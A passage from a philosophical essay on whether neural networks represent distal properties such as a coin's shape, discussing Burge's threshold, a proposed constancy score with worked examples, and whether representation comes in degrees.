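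Finding the image pattern behind a network's answer is not enough to show that the answer is only about the image. Researchers also have to find conditions in which the pattern occurs without the property, or the property without the pattern. They could remove one cue at a time, such as the tilted coin's shadow or the grain of the table, and check whether the network still judges the coin's shape correctly. If it succeeds with several different cues, no simple pattern is common to all its successes, and the coin's shape better explains them.

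### One property at a time

Burge's threshold applies to each property separately, so a network could represent material distally without representing shape. In human vision, too, constancy seems to be more limited for gloss than for shape. *Deep Learning* notes that convolutional networks have an advantage over other designs in learning to handle changes of position, size and rotation, but not changes of lighting or one object hiding another. This advantage doesn't guarantee success, as the results on unusual poses show, but it is another reason to expect different results for different properties.

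This also gives the other-property reading its best case, because a cat's fur can be more stable than its silhouette, and some of the faint patterns that people ignore may come from real surfaces too. But defenders of this reading must also show constancy. If a network shows constancy for fur, its only mistake is about what the label "cat" should depend on.

Constancy itself clearly comes in degrees. Balthazar describes a range from perfect to imperfect constancies, and *Stability by Degrees* reviews a tradition in experimental psychology that found only partial stability in what people perceive. For a tilted coin, one could measure it as

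constancy = (reported shape − projected shape) / (real shape − projected shape),

where shape means height divided by width. A coin tilted by 60 degrees has a real shape of 1 and a projected shape of 0.5. An observer who reports 0.9 scores 0.8, while one who reports 0.6 scores 0.2.

The score can mislead if researchers test only the coin. An observer who reports 0.6 for both the coin and the upright oval token, whose real shape is 0.5, scores 0.2 on the coin but has no shape constancy. That observer judges every such ellipse to be slightly rounder than it is. The score is evidence of shape constancy only if the observer reports the coin as rounder than the token.

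If constancy is gradual, perhaps representation is too. A supporter of this view can point out that any cut-off, such as a score of 0.5 or a range of 45 degrees, would be arbitrary, and that small improvements in training can move a network past it without any obvious change in kind. A defender of a threshold can answer that a state either can be mistaken about the coin's real shape or it can't. A report of 0.6 is badly wrong if it is about the coin but only slightly wrong if it is about the ellipse, so we have to know which it is about before we can say how accurate it is.

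It seems best to combine the two views. A network passes the threshold for representing a property when that property explains its successes and errors better than any image pattern does, including in combinations missing from its training. Above the threshold, the representation can vary in accuracy and range. Some cases may be borderline, because the property and an image pattern explain the network's results about equally well. A network that can tell the coin from the token only on a wooden table, at tilts of up to 20 degrees, would probably be one.
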